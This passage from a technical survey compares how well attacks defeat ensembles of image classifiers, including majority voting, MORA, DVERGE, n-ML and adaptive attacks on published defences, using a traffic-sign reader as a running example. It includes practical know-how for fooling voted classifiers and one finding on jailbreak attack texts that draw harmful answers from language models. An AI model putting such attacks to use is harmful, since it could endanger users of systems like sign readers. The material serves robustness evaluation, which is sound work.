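An attacker can avoid this problem by trying every group of members that is just large enough to win the vote. For the sign reader, these are the 3 possible pairs. An ensemble of five has 10 such groups, and an ensemble of nine has 126. Devvrit and colleagues call the method inefficient for that reason and use it only on ensembles of three.

### Reweighting the members as the attack runs

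In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) soften the vote by dividing each member's logits by a "temperature" of 0.1 before converting them to probabilities. If a network's logit for "20" is 0.5 higher than its logit for "70", and all other classes have negligible probability, the usual conversion gives "20" a probability of 62%. The softened vote gives it 99.3%, which is almost a whole vote but still varies smoothly with the logits.

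MORA (model-reweighing attack) then weights each member by the rate at which the true class's lead in the ensemble changes as its lead in that member changes. Members that are already wrong get a weight of zero. Among the others, the softened vote gives far more weight to those about to switch. If "20" leads by 0.1, 0.5 and 2 points in the three networks, the first gets about 30 times the weight of the second, and the third gets almost none. MORA therefore behaves much like the weakest-member attack, except that it divides its effort when two members are about equally close to switching.

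Each step sums the members' logits using these weights, mixes the result with the ensemble's own output, and moves the image along the sign of the gradient. Before mixing, MORA divides both sets of scores by the current lead of the true class. Without such rescaling, a confident ensemble can leave the attacker with no gradient to follow. At a temperature of 0.1, a lead of 2 points gives a softened vote of 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify this kind of rounding as a major reason PGD overestimates robustness, and derive the scaling factor that minimizes the error.

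In tests on three soft-voting ensembles, MORA took 7 to 31 steps to surpass what PGD and three other gradient attacks achieved in 500. A version without the weights was faster at first but made little progress after about ten steps.

The table compares the costs for a majority voter. For every smallest majority, it adds up one step against each group.

| Attack | Gradients per step, 3 members | 5 members | 9 members |
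|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits or losses | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Weakest correct member | 1 (and 3 forward passes) | 1 (and 5) | 1 (and 9) |
| Every smallest majority | 6 | 30 | 630 |
| MORA | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Even the entry that needs the most computation is practical to run. Trying all 126 majorities of nine members takes 94,500 gradients, or 189,000 passes, at the 150 steps that Devvrit and colleagues use. This would take a few minutes per image at the speed that Sharif and colleagues measured for one small traffic-sign network.

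### Three hardened networks and a vote

Devvrit and colleagues tested their attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Their members had all gone through adversarial training, but with different loss functions. Plain PGD training minimises the loss on attacked images, TRADES balances accuracy on normal images against robustness, and MART also takes into account whether the network gets the image right. Alone, the three networks kept a robust accuracy of 46.94%, 54.08% and 54.86% under AutoAttack, a standard series of attacks. (Devvrit and colleagues ran only the two improved versions of PGD in that series, because the other two attacks fooled just one more image in a sample of 1,000.)

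They began with an ensemble that summed the logits of these three networks, but its accuracy under attack was only 51.9%, lower than that of TRADES or MART alone. TRADES correctly classified 65.5% of the images made against this ensemble and MART 66.8%, but the PGD network only 48.8%. Its logits pulled the sum towards the wrong class even when the other two networks were mostly right. A majority vote would have classified many of those images correctly, so the team switched to voting and looked for attacks suited to it. The next table shows the robust accuracy of three voted ensembles.

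| Attack | Three TRADES copies | Two TRADES, one PGD | PGD, MART, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on summed logits | 58.85% | 64.95% | 65.22% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss on the best pair | 58.28% | 58.83% | 60.59% |
| FAB on the weakest member | 56.62% | 57.54% | 59.03% |
| AutoAttack on the weakest member | 54.9% | 56.03% | 57.32% |

Under the logit-sum attack, the mixed ensemble beats its best member by more than 10 percentage points. Under the weakest-member attack, the gain is about 2.5 points, and three copies of TRADES gain only 0.8 points over one. The logit-sum attack also exaggerates the benefit of diversity, putting the mixed ensemble 6.4 points ahead of the three copies, compared with 2.4 points under the weakest-member attack.

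The small benefit roughly matches the geometry. The average cosine between perturbations was 0.485 for two TRADES networks and 0.365 for a TRADES network and a MART network. If the decision boundaries were flat and the margins equal, fooling both networks would take 16% more distance than fooling one for the first pair, and 21% more for the second. The comparison is loose because these distances are in the L2 norm, while the attack budget here is in L∞.

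The weakest-member rule is not always the stronger attack. With ordinary PGD in place of AutoAttack, summing the logits reduced the accuracy of three TRADES copies to 57.18%, while attacking the weakest member reduced it to 58.88%. For the mixed ensemble, the two methods were nearly equal, at just over 63%. But with FAB, the mixed ensemble's accuracy was 77.05% under the logit sum and 59.63% under the weakest-member rule. FAB stops close to the boundary of whatever it attacks, and the vote evidently does not change at the boundary of the summed logits.

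Attacking every pair did worse than attacking the weakest member, partly because the pair attack used a simpler optimiser than AutoAttack. Another reason is that Devvrit and colleagues report the accuracy under the single most successful pair. An attacker would try all three pairs on every image and keep whichever worked, which can only lower the figure. Concentrating on pairs did help a little, since the mixed ensemble kept 61.26% accuracy when the same loss was summed over all three members.

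They then tested all 35 trios that can be formed from seven training methods. The best trio combined plain PGD, TRADES-AWP and PGD+HE. It kept 59.84%, compared with 57.6% for TRADES-AWP alone, even though it included the least robust of the seven networks. Without TRADES-AWP in the pool, the best trio kept 59.2%, 4.3 points more than the best remaining network. Voting helped most when no member was much stronger than the rest.

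Devvrit and colleagues propose a shortcut that avoids attacking every trio. The designer makes adversarial images against single networks and counts how many each trio still classifies correctly by majority vote. These transferred attacks were of some use for choosing members. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking under joint attack (Kendall's τ of about 0.5), and its top three always included the trio that was best under joint attack.

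Devvrit and colleagues conclude that voting is better than summing logits. In a pool of five similarly robust networks, the best summed trio they tested had 57.9% robust accuracy and the best voted trio had 59.17%. But AutoAttack can use the exact gradient of a summed ensemble and needs a substitute gradient for a voted one, so part of the difference may come from a weaker attack on the voted trio.

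Yu, Gao and Xu found the opposite with MORA. They tested three adversarially trained networks from DVERGE, a defence that trains members on images made against one another, also on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03. Under PGD, voting kept 55.35% accuracy and summing the logits kept 44.69%. Under the strongest form of MORA, which also tries every wrong class as a target, voting fell to 38.24%, below the 42.63% for summed logits. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because MORA counts a tie as a successful attack, whereas the voter of Devvrit and colleagues picks one of the three answers at random. Yu, Gao and Xu did not run MORA on the ensembles of Devvrit and colleagues, so the 57.32% and 59.84% are upper limits that a newer attack might well lower.

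### Attacking the vote with queries alone

The missing gradient does not affect a black-box attacker who relies on queries. RayS, an attack designed for this setting, chooses a direction that moves each pixel value up or down by the same amount, then uses binary search to find how far the image must move before the output changes. It then reverses the direction for a block of pixels and keeps the reversal if the output changes at a shorter distance. The blocks get smaller as the search continues.

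Devvrit and colleagues ran RayS on about 2,500 images. The mixed ensemble kept 62.57% accuracy, with an uncertainty of about 2 points either way at that sample size. An attacker who saw only the output therefore fooled about 5 percentage points fewer images than one who knew everything and attacked the weakest member. RayS still did better than AutoAttack on the summed logits, which left 65.22%. AutoAttack had access to every parameter of all three networks, but the summed logits were the wrong substitute for the vote.

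RayS left three TRADES copies with 62.6% accuracy, almost the same as the mixed ensemble. Devvrit and colleagues report neither the number of queries nor a RayS result for a single network, so the test doesn't show whether voting makes an attack take more queries.

The voter's rule affects how much the attacker learns from each query. Under majority voting, fooling one of three members does not change the output, so the attacker can't detect that progress. Under unanimity, the system stops answering as soon as one member switches, so the attacker can see when the first member is fooled and keep it fooled while working on the others.

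### Newer algorithms and current practice

Since MORA, much of the work on attacking several models at once has aimed at transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews methods such as AdaEA, SVRE and CWA, which use the models' gradients to adjust how much weight each model gets during the attack. SMER attacks the models one after another in small batches and uses reinforcement learning to set their weights. All of these methods aim for an image that fools models outside the set, so they don't stop once they have fooled a majority or account for a voter.

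*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) chooses which object detectors to attack by starting with the two whose gradients have the lowest cosine similarity. It then repeatedly adds the detector whose highest cosine similarity with those already chosen is lowest. This makes sense for an attacker who wants to fool unknown detectors. An attacker who knows the members of a majority voter, and finds them equally robust, would instead attack the majority whose gradients are most alike.

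Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count how many different inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models at least once each. Their algorithm attacks all the models jointly, keeps the resulting input, removes the models that input fooled and repeats the attack on the rest. If a joint attack fools none of them, the algorithm tries one model alone.

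They prove that the count k̂ stays within a known factor of the smallest possible count k*:

k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) k*

Here τ is the number of models to fool, and α is the fraction of the best possible result that the joint attack is guaranteed to achieve in each round. With 17 models to fool and a perfect attack (α = 1), the algorithm uses at most 3.8 times as many inputs as necessary. But nobody can guarantee any α above zero with an efficient attack, because an attack with that guarantee would always find an adversarial example for a single network if one existed, and that problem is NP-hard. Efficient attacks can therefore miss adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy measured by attacking a voted ensemble is only an upper limit.

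A vote can succeed even when the count is low. If three inputs each fool a different three of nine members, they cover the whole pool, but each vote is still 6–3 for the right answer. Only an input that fools at least five members is certain to deprive the right answer of its majority.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also gave 20 varied digit classifiers further training on images labelled by one teacher network. Afterwards, an attacker needed clearly fewer inputs to fool 85% of the pool, although attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before. Members trained on the same automatic labels may therefore develop shared weaknesses that testing each member separately doesn't reveal.

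Recent defences often avoid the hard vote. *Learning from Peers* (2025), for example, averages its members' outputs and makes its adversarial images with the gradient of that average. Yu, Xu and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard for testing, but point to earlier evidence that it overestimates the robustness of ensemble defences. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) instead designed attacks for a particular defence, a network that combines predictions from its own layers, and cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

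Scionis and colleagues argue that testers using AutoAttack cannot tell whether a defence is strong or the attack is weak, and cannot balance the attack's computation against its accuracy. They run several attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, and keep the smallest one found for each image. A greedy procedure chooses the attacks and divides a fixed number of passes among them. With 4,000 passes, their method matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under the L2 norm, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes.

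Their test is not specific to voting, but keeping the best result for each image would suit a voted ensemble well. Devvrit and colleagues' logit-sum, weakest-member and pair attacks probably fail on partly different images. Counting an image as fooled when any of these attacks succeeds gives a robust accuracy no higher than the lowest from any single attack.

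## Experiments that compare transferred attacks with joint attacks

Measuring how much an attacker gains from access to every member requires running both a transferred attack and a joint attack on the same ensemble. In the few studies that do this, the difference in the ensemble's accuracy under the two attacks ranges from zero to more than 50 percentage points. Part of that range is due to perturbation size, and much of the rest is due to how the members were trained.

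### Five ImageNet networks

Perdomo and Singer downloaded five networks trained on ImageNet photographs (two ResNets, two VGGs and a DenseNet) and picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Their attacks could change each photograph by at most 0.8 in the L2 norm. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so a change of 0.8 spread evenly over them shifts each value by about half a brightness step on a scale of 0 to 255.

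The experiment compared three attacks on five networks. The first was a transferred attack, chosen by making images against each network separately and keeping the attack that did the most damage across all five. The second targeted the average of the five networks' logits, and the third used PGD to optimise a single image against the sum of all five losses.

| Attack | Mean member accuracy | Networks fooled, out of five | Images that at least one network still gets right |
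|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on one network | 70.2% | 1.5 | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged networks | 26.2% | 3.7 | 55% |
| One jointly optimised image | 16.2% | 4.2 | 36% |

The attack on one network typically fooled that network and, about half the time, one other. The joint attack fooled more than four of the five on average.

Perdomo and Singer did not consider voting, and the mean accuracy of an ensemble's members can differ from the accuracy of their majority vote. Suppose five classifiers label 100 attacked images. If exactly three classifiers are correct on every image, the mean accuracy is 60% and the majority vote is always correct. If all five are correct on 60 images and all five are wrong on the other 40, the mean is still 60%, but the vote is correct on only 60 images.

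The last column of the table puts bounds on how many images a majority vote would have classified correctly. Under the joint attack, the five networks gave 81 correct answers in total, spread over 36 images. A correct majority needs three correct answers on the same image, so the vote would have been right on between 3 and 22 images. The same reasoning gives 7 to 38 images for the attack on the average, and 51 to 99 for the attack on one network. A majority vote would therefore have survived most of the transferred attacks and, at best, about a fifth of the joint ones.

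Part of the difference between the second and third rows may come from the optimiser. The attack on the average used a momentum method normally run for five steps, although Perdomo and Singer also tried nearby settings and reported the best result. The joint attack took 40 steps and used a loss that leaves out networks it has already fooled. The large gap between the first row and the other two depends on the allowed changes being tiny. When Liu, Chen and colleagues allowed changes more than forty times as large on similar networks, most images made to attack one network also fooled the others.

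### Single-member attacks that fail at any size

Perdomo and Singer also attacked five linear classifiers of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. For each classifier, they blanked out a random 75% of the pixels in the training images, so the five relied on mostly different pixels. Because the classifiers were linear, Perdomo and Singer could calculate the best joint attack exactly.

At an L2 budget of 1.3, the optimal randomised attack, which picks at random among several prepared images, reduced the accuracy of the hardest member to fool to 16.8%. The best single joint image did about as well at a budget of 1.57, about 20% more, and the attack on the averaged classifier did so at 2.1, or 62% more. The attacks on single members still left that accuracy at 99% or higher at a budget of 40, which is effectively no limit, since an all-black and an all-white image of this size are only 28 apart.

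This is close to the case of perpendicular normals. An attack on one member mainly changes the pixels that this member uses, and changing those pixels further has little effect on the other members.

The digit experiment also shows that a practical joint attack can be much weaker than the best one. At a budget of 1.3, the exact randomised attack left a mean accuracy of 13.4%, compared with 34.6% when Perdomo and Singer replaced the exact search with PGD on the summed losses. They had chosen a budget between the smallest and largest margins, so for some images there may be no perturbation that fools every classifier, and PGD is then not guaranteed to find the best compromise. There is no exact search to compare with for deep networks, so a better joint attack might lower the 16.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

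### Teaching members to be wrong in different ways

An attack can fool most members and still not force a wrong output if the fooled members give different wrong answers. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, point out that different networks are unlikely to put the same adversarial image in the same wrong class. In n-ML, Sharif and colleagues train the members to be even less likely to agree on a wrong class.

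Each member of n-ML has its own derangement, a reshuffling of the class labels in which no label keeps its place. During training, the member learns to give unaltered images their usual labels and attacked images the labels that its derangement puts in their place. In the sign reader, AlexNet might learn to read an attacked 20 sign as 50, VGG16 as 80 and EfficientNet-B0 as 100. An unaltered 20 sign then gets three votes for 20, while an attacked one gets a single vote for each of three classes. No class reaches an agreement threshold of two, so the voter gives no output and can flag the sign as suspicious.

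The number of classes limits this scheme. Each derangement excludes one class for a given image, so with ten classes at most nine members can all give different answers. For any attacked image, some members of an 18-member CIFAR-10 ensemble must therefore learn the same answer. The German traffic-sign benchmark has 43 classes, enough for all 18 members to give different answers.

n-ML resisted transferred attacks very well. With nine members on CIFAR-10, a black-box attacker never succeeded, and the ensemble classified 94.50% of unaltered images correctly. On traffic signs, a grey-box attacker succeeded on 1.56% of images, and accuracy on unaltered images was 98.30%. A white-box attack that used all the parameters of 18 traffic-sign members succeeded on up to 8.20% of images, with accuracy on unaltered images between 86.01% and 93.19%.

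Full knowledge raised the attacker's success rate about fivefold, even though the white-box ensembles lost 5 to 12 points of clean accuracy compared with the grey-box result. But 8.20% is still remarkably low for a joint attack. One reason is that attacks count as failures if they only make the voter abstain, although abstention would leave a car without a speed limit.

The attack may also have been too weak. It takes 40 steps towards each wrong class, while Devvrit and colleagues used 150 steps against ensembles of three. It may well take more than 150 steps to bring many members to the same wrong answer, because their training pushes them towards different ones. No other researchers appear to have published an attack on n-ML since 2019, so the white-box figure still comes only from its designers' own test. Caution is warranted because Philippon and Gagné (2023) note in *Improved Robustness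 Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed specifically for them.

The computation needed was small. For one CIFAR-10 image and 18 members, the attack takes

9 wrong classes × 40 steps × 18 members = 6,480 gradients

compared with 40 for an untargeted attack on a single model. The ratio is 162, but only a factor of 18 comes from redundancy. The other factor of nine comes from trying every wrong class, which an attacker who wants one particular output can skip. A traffic sign has 42 wrong classes, so the full attack takes 30,240 gradients. At the speed that Sharif and colleagues measured for one traffic-sign network, that is about a minute's work.

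### Teaching members to resist each other's attacks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, train each member of an ensemble to correctly classify images that would fool the others. They first train the members normally. Then they take two training images, say a cat and a ship, and alter the ship image within a small budget until a hidden layer of one member responds almost as it does to the cat. The altered image still looks like a ship, and the other members train on it with the label "ship". The procedure rotates through all the members, so each learns not to rely on the features that mislead the rest.

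Yang and colleagues' training method worked very well against attacks transferred from one ensemble member to another. They tested it with three small networks on CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 0.03, using images that all three classified correctly. Only 3% to 6% of the adversarial images that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under ADP, an earlier method for training diverse members. Under GAL, another earlier method, two of the three members remained so similar that more than 80% of attacks on one also fooled the other.

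If no more than 6% of one member's adversarial images fool each of the other two, both of the others are right on at least 88% of them, and so is a majority vote. But when Yang and colleagues attacked all three members together, the ensemble classified only 2.2% of images correctly. The ensemble averages its members' probabilities, and a hard vote might have done somewhat better, but the voting rule is unlikely to explain such a large difference. DVERGE makes the members' weaknesses different but doesn't remove them, and a joint attack can exploit several in one image.

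The table shows accuracy at a budget of 0.03. The transferred attacks used separate, ordinarily trained ensembles as substitutes.

| Ensemble | No attack | Transferred attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ordinary members | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 DVERGE members | 91.3% | 51.0% | 2.2% |
| 8 DVERGE members | 91.1% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| 3 adversarially trained members | 77.2% | 73.2% | 48.2% |
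| 8 adversarially trained members | 79.4% | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| 8 members with both kinds of training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 40.8% |

For ordinary members, the joint attack had no advantage because the transferred attack already fooled the ensemble every time. Two differences may explain why attacks on one network rarely fooled a majority in the ImageNet experiment. The budget of 0.03 here allows each value to change by almost eight brightness steps, while the ImageNet budget averaged about half a step. The members here also shared one architecture, as did the networks in the substitutes.

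The transferred attack was also unusually thorough. For every image, Yang and colleagues made 30 adversarial versions from three substitute ensembles, and counted the defence as successful only if it classified all 30 correctly. With 100 steps per version and substitutes of three, five and eight networks, that comes to 16,000 gradients per image. The joint attack on eight DVERGE members took five runs of 50 steps, or 2,000 gradients. It did far more damage with an eighth of the computation because it used the gradients of the ensemble it was attacking.

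Adding members helped DVERGE ensembles much more than adversarially trained ones. Going from three to eight DVERGE members raised accuracy by 14 points under transferred attacks and by 8.5 points under joint attacks. For adversarially trained members, the same increase added less than 2 points under transferred attacks and 0.7 points under joint attacks. However, making each member robust mattered much more in this experiment than having many members. Three adversarially trained members resisted the joint attack more than four times as often as eight DVERGE members, although their clean accuracy was about 14 points lower.

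A tester who used only transferred attacks would choose the wrong defence. Among the ensembles of eight, combining both kinds of training gave the highest accuracy under transfer, 76.8%, but adversarial training alone was 8 points better under the joint attack. Tuning DVERGE produces the same conflict. With five members, raising the training perturbation from 0.05 to 0.07 increased accuracy under transfer from 57.2% to 66.5%, but reduced accuracy under a joint attack with a budget of 0.01 from 48.9% to 42.3%.

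Yang and colleagues suspect that some pairs of members are responsible. In the five-member ensemble trained at 0.07, 79% of attacks on the second member also fooled the fourth, and 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second, even though most other pairs had become less vulnerable to each other. An average over all pairs hides such a weak pair, but in an ensemble of three, fooling both of its members would be enough to make the correct answer lose the majority vote.

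Comparing a joint attack with a transferred one can show that the joint attack is too weak. When Yang and colleagues tested ADP with eight members and a budget of 0.02, the joint attack left 4.9% accuracy and the transferred attack only 0.4%. An attacker with all the parameters can also use the transferred images, so a joint attack that does worse than transfer must have missed some adversarial images. Yang and colleagues suspect that ADP obscures the gradients instead of making the ensemble robust. A joint attack that beats transfer can still be far from the best possible, as MORA's results against DVERGE members showed.

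### Transfer between current networks

A voter's apparent protection against transferred attacks also depends on how effective those attacks are, and they have improved greatly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compares many of them under the same conditions: 1,000 ImageNet-type images, an L∞ budget of 16/255, ten steps and ResNet-50 as the directly attacked network. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified.

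| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack (I-FGSM) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| With momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, unlike the convolutional networks in the other columns. Attacks crafted on ResNet-50 fool the transformers less often, which supports mixing architectures. But the choice of attack matters at least as much, since GRA fools ViT more often than the plain attack fools VGG-16, a convolutional network like ResNet-50.

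These rates let us estimate how often a majority vote of ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT would fail if the attacker knew only ResNet-50. Under the plain attack, at least two of the three would be wrong on between 36% and 44% of images. Under GRA, at least two would be wrong on 82% or more, because ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are both wrong on at least that many. Adding two unknown members therefore stops more than half of the plain attacks but fewer than a fifth of the GRA attacks, even though the attacker has the same knowledge and perturbation budget in both cases. A joint attack on all three models would do at least as well as GRA, but it could not do much better at this budget.

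The error rates include images that a network would have misclassified without the attack. This matters most for the adversarially trained network in the comparison. Its error rate rises only from 39.7% under the plain attack to 49.7% under GRA, so the attack probably doesn't cause most of its errors.

Members that are individually robust can still be vulnerable to attacks made against other members. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions of the same networks. For the transfer test, they made adversarial images against four small networks of each kind and tested them on eight larger ones of each kind. They made the images from 2,000 ImageNet photographs, again with a budget of 16/255, using an attack called MIG, which combines gradients calculated at 20 brightness levels between a black image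 and the actual one. The next table shows the larger networks' accuracy on these images.

| Images made against | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Against an adversarially trained target, the choice of substitute makes a difference of 35 points. The targets are the same with either substitute, so their lower accuracy on normal images cannot explain the difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads networks to rely on similar robust features, which become a shared weakness. When attacks were transferred between adversarially trained convolutional networks, the targets kept only 9.02% accuracy.

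One column of the DVERGE results may overstate robustness to transferred attacks. Yang and colleagues measured 73% to 77% accuracy under transfer for ensembles with adversarial training, but they used ordinary networks as substitutes, which are the worst substitutes for such targets according to Awad and colleagues. An attacker who trained robust substitutes would probably do much better, although the two studies used different image sets, budgets and attacks.

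### How the members of a pool differ

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues built three pools of 20 handwritten-digit classifiers to see how the kind of variation among the classifiers affects the number of different inputs an attacker needs. In the first pool, only the random starting weights differed. In the second, the training data and settings varied as well. The third also mixed architectures, with 16 convolutional networks and four simpler ones.

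At an L∞ budget of 0.05, the attacker needed substantially more inputs to fool a given share of the mixed pool than to fool the same share of either other pool, and the mixed pool kept its advantage at larger budgets. Different starting weights are the easiest kind of redundancy to add, but here they offered less protection than different architectures. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the mixed pool was also more accurate (99.2%, compared with 98.0% and 98.3%) and its convolutional networks may have been harder to fool individually.

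The loss of protection after training on a shared teacher's labels is easier to interpret, because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared the same 20 classifiers before and after that training. They found a similar loss in language models. For a pool of eight models, the average number of attack texts needed to get a harmful answer from every model fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after fine-tuning on outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

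A count of one at 50% coverage means that a single image fools at least ten of the 20 members, which leaves no correct majority, although the study does not test a vote. A higher count is weaker evidence of safety, because the joint attack (PGD with 40 steps and three random starts) may miss an image that would fool ten members.

### What the parameters are worth

Most attackers will know something useful about the system, but not everything. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that the system uses DVERGE and trains separate DVERGE ensembles as substitutes. The table shows the accuracy of the eight-member ensemble at different L∞ budgets.

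| What the attacker uses | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute ensembles | 85.2% | 76.0% | 65.0% | 50.2% |
| Substitutes trained with DVERGE | 77.7% | 57.3% | 32.0% | 13.9% |
| The members' own parameters | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% |

For DVERGE on 32-by-32-pixel images, an attacker who has the parameters needs a perturbation budget of 0.01 to reduce accuracy to about 57%. An attacker who knows only the training method needs 0.02, and one with ordinary substitute models needs between 0.03 and 0.04. Hiding the parameters therefore doubles the necessary perturbation, and hiding the training method as well more than triples it. Secrecy gives ordinary members almost no protection, since attacks from ordinary substitutes reduced their accuracy to 9.7% at 0.01 and to 0% at 0.03.

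An attacker who lacks this knowledge mainly needs more training time. Three DVERGE members took 10.5 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with one hour for three ordinary networks. The attacker only has to train the substitutes once and can use them for every later image.

Parameters cannot always be kept secret. Perdomo and Singer assume the attacker has full knowledge of the networks, partly because many practitioners use ones that anyone can download. Yang and colleagues write that DVERGE needs adversarial training to withstand white-box attacks and ordinary computer security to keep the system intact, and they cite work showing that attackers can recover parameters from queries alone. The manufacturer of the sign reader would probably start from public versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 and retrain them on traffic signs. The final parameters would be secret, but an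 attacker could download the same networks and retrain them on the same public benchmark.

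## Ensemble defences that were attacked again by other researchers

Many of the white-box figures so far come from designers attacking their own defences, as Sharif and colleagues did with n-ML and Yang and colleagues did with DVERGE. A designer whose attack fails can publish a good result, and so has little reason to look for a better attack. Other researchers have more reason to look, and since 2017 several teams have built attacks specifically for published ensembles. These attacks usually reduce accuracy to a small fraction of what the designers reported.

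### Combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each, using up to 100 test images per dataset. Their attack searches for the smallest successful change to an image, measured by the L2 norm, so the results show how much more an attacker must change an image to defeat each combination.

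The first combination was feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi. One classifier processes the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and the system rejects the image if the predicted probabilities differ too much between any two of them. This is N-version machine learning with one model on different inputs and a voter that requires near-unanimity. The designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy on an equal mix of normal and attacked images, but those attacks did not take the defence into account. The attack by He and colleagues followed the gradients for the original and the smoothed copy together. The copy with fewer colour levels gave no useful gradient, because a small change usually rounds to the same level, so they only checked at each step whether the image passed the full test.

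The second defence, by Abbasi and Gagné, used 21 networks to classify digits. One is a generalist that covers all ten digits. The others are specialists, with a pair for each digit, one covering the digits it is most often confused with under attack and one covering the rest. The system is fully confident in a digit only if the generalist and every specialist that covers that digit agree on it. Exactly one specialist in each pair covers any given digit, so eleven networks have to agree. He et al. picked a wrong digit at random and minimised the sum of the losses of the eleven networks that cover it.

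For the third, they combined three independently developed detectors of adversarial images and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. Their attack treats rejection as an eleventh class, whose score is higher than all others whenever the detector with the highest adversarial score flags the image. It then searches for an image that the defence assigns to a wrong class other than rejection.

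All three attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average L2 change they needed.

| Combination | No defence | Strongest squeezing method alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Generalist and specialists, digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

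On digits, feature squeezing more than triples the change needed to fool the system, but most of that increase comes from reducing the colours. Combining the methods adds only 23%. On CIFAR-10, the attack on colour reduction alone must have missed images closer to the originals, because it needed larger changes than the attack on the combination, and any image that gets past the whole system also fools the classifier on the reduced-colour copy. The other figures in the table may be too high for the same reason.

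The specialists increased the change an attacker had to make to the image by 81%. If eleven networks had perpendicular normals and equal margins, the increase would be 230%. Even the 81% may be partly an artefact, since the attack on the undefended network appears to have accepted any wrong digit, while the attack on the specialists had to produce a particular one. When that digit was one often confused with the original, the average change was only 1.86.

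He and colleagues suggest that the detectors added little because attacks transfer between them. Images made against either of two detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time, but images made against the third fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. The joint attack got past all three with a change of 0.18, even though a test using only images made against the third would have suggested that the detectors complemented each other well.

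### Diversity training, output codes and mixed precision

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports new attacks on thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Three were ensembles, all tested on CIFAR-10 under L∞ budgets.

| Defence | How it combines its members | Designers' figure | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
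| ADP | Adds up probabilities | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Output codes | Picks the nearest codeword | 57% at 0.031 | Under 5% at 0.031 |
| EMPIR | Majority vote | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

ADP, the diversity training that Yang and colleagues used as a baseline, rewards ensemble members for differing in how they spread probability across the wrong classes. Given a 20 speed-limit sign, AlexNet and VGG16 might both favour 20, with AlexNet putting its remaining probability on 70 and VGG16 on 50. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) reported that ADP greatly reduced the transfer of adversarial examples between members and argued that this made the ensemble more robust.

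The original attacks on the full ensemble were too short. PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could change a pixel value by at most one full budget. The allowed range is twice that wide, so an attack that started near one end could not reach the other. This may explain why, as Tramèr and colleagues noticed in the original results, PGD often did worse from a random start than from the unaltered image.

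Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Fifty steps reduced it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. For the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues switched to the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times left no image correctly classified. Ordinary PGD removed most of ADP's apparent robustness once it ran for long enough, although Yang and colleagues suspected ADP of obscuring its gradients.

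Verma and Swami used output codes to give each network in the ensemble a different task, hoping that attacks would then not transfer between networks. Each class has a codeword, a string of bits, and each network learns to predict one of the bits. AlexNet, for example, might learn to output 1 for the signs 20, 50 and 100 and 0 for the others. The system picks the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' combined output, so, as in an error-correcting code, a few wrong bits need not change the answer.

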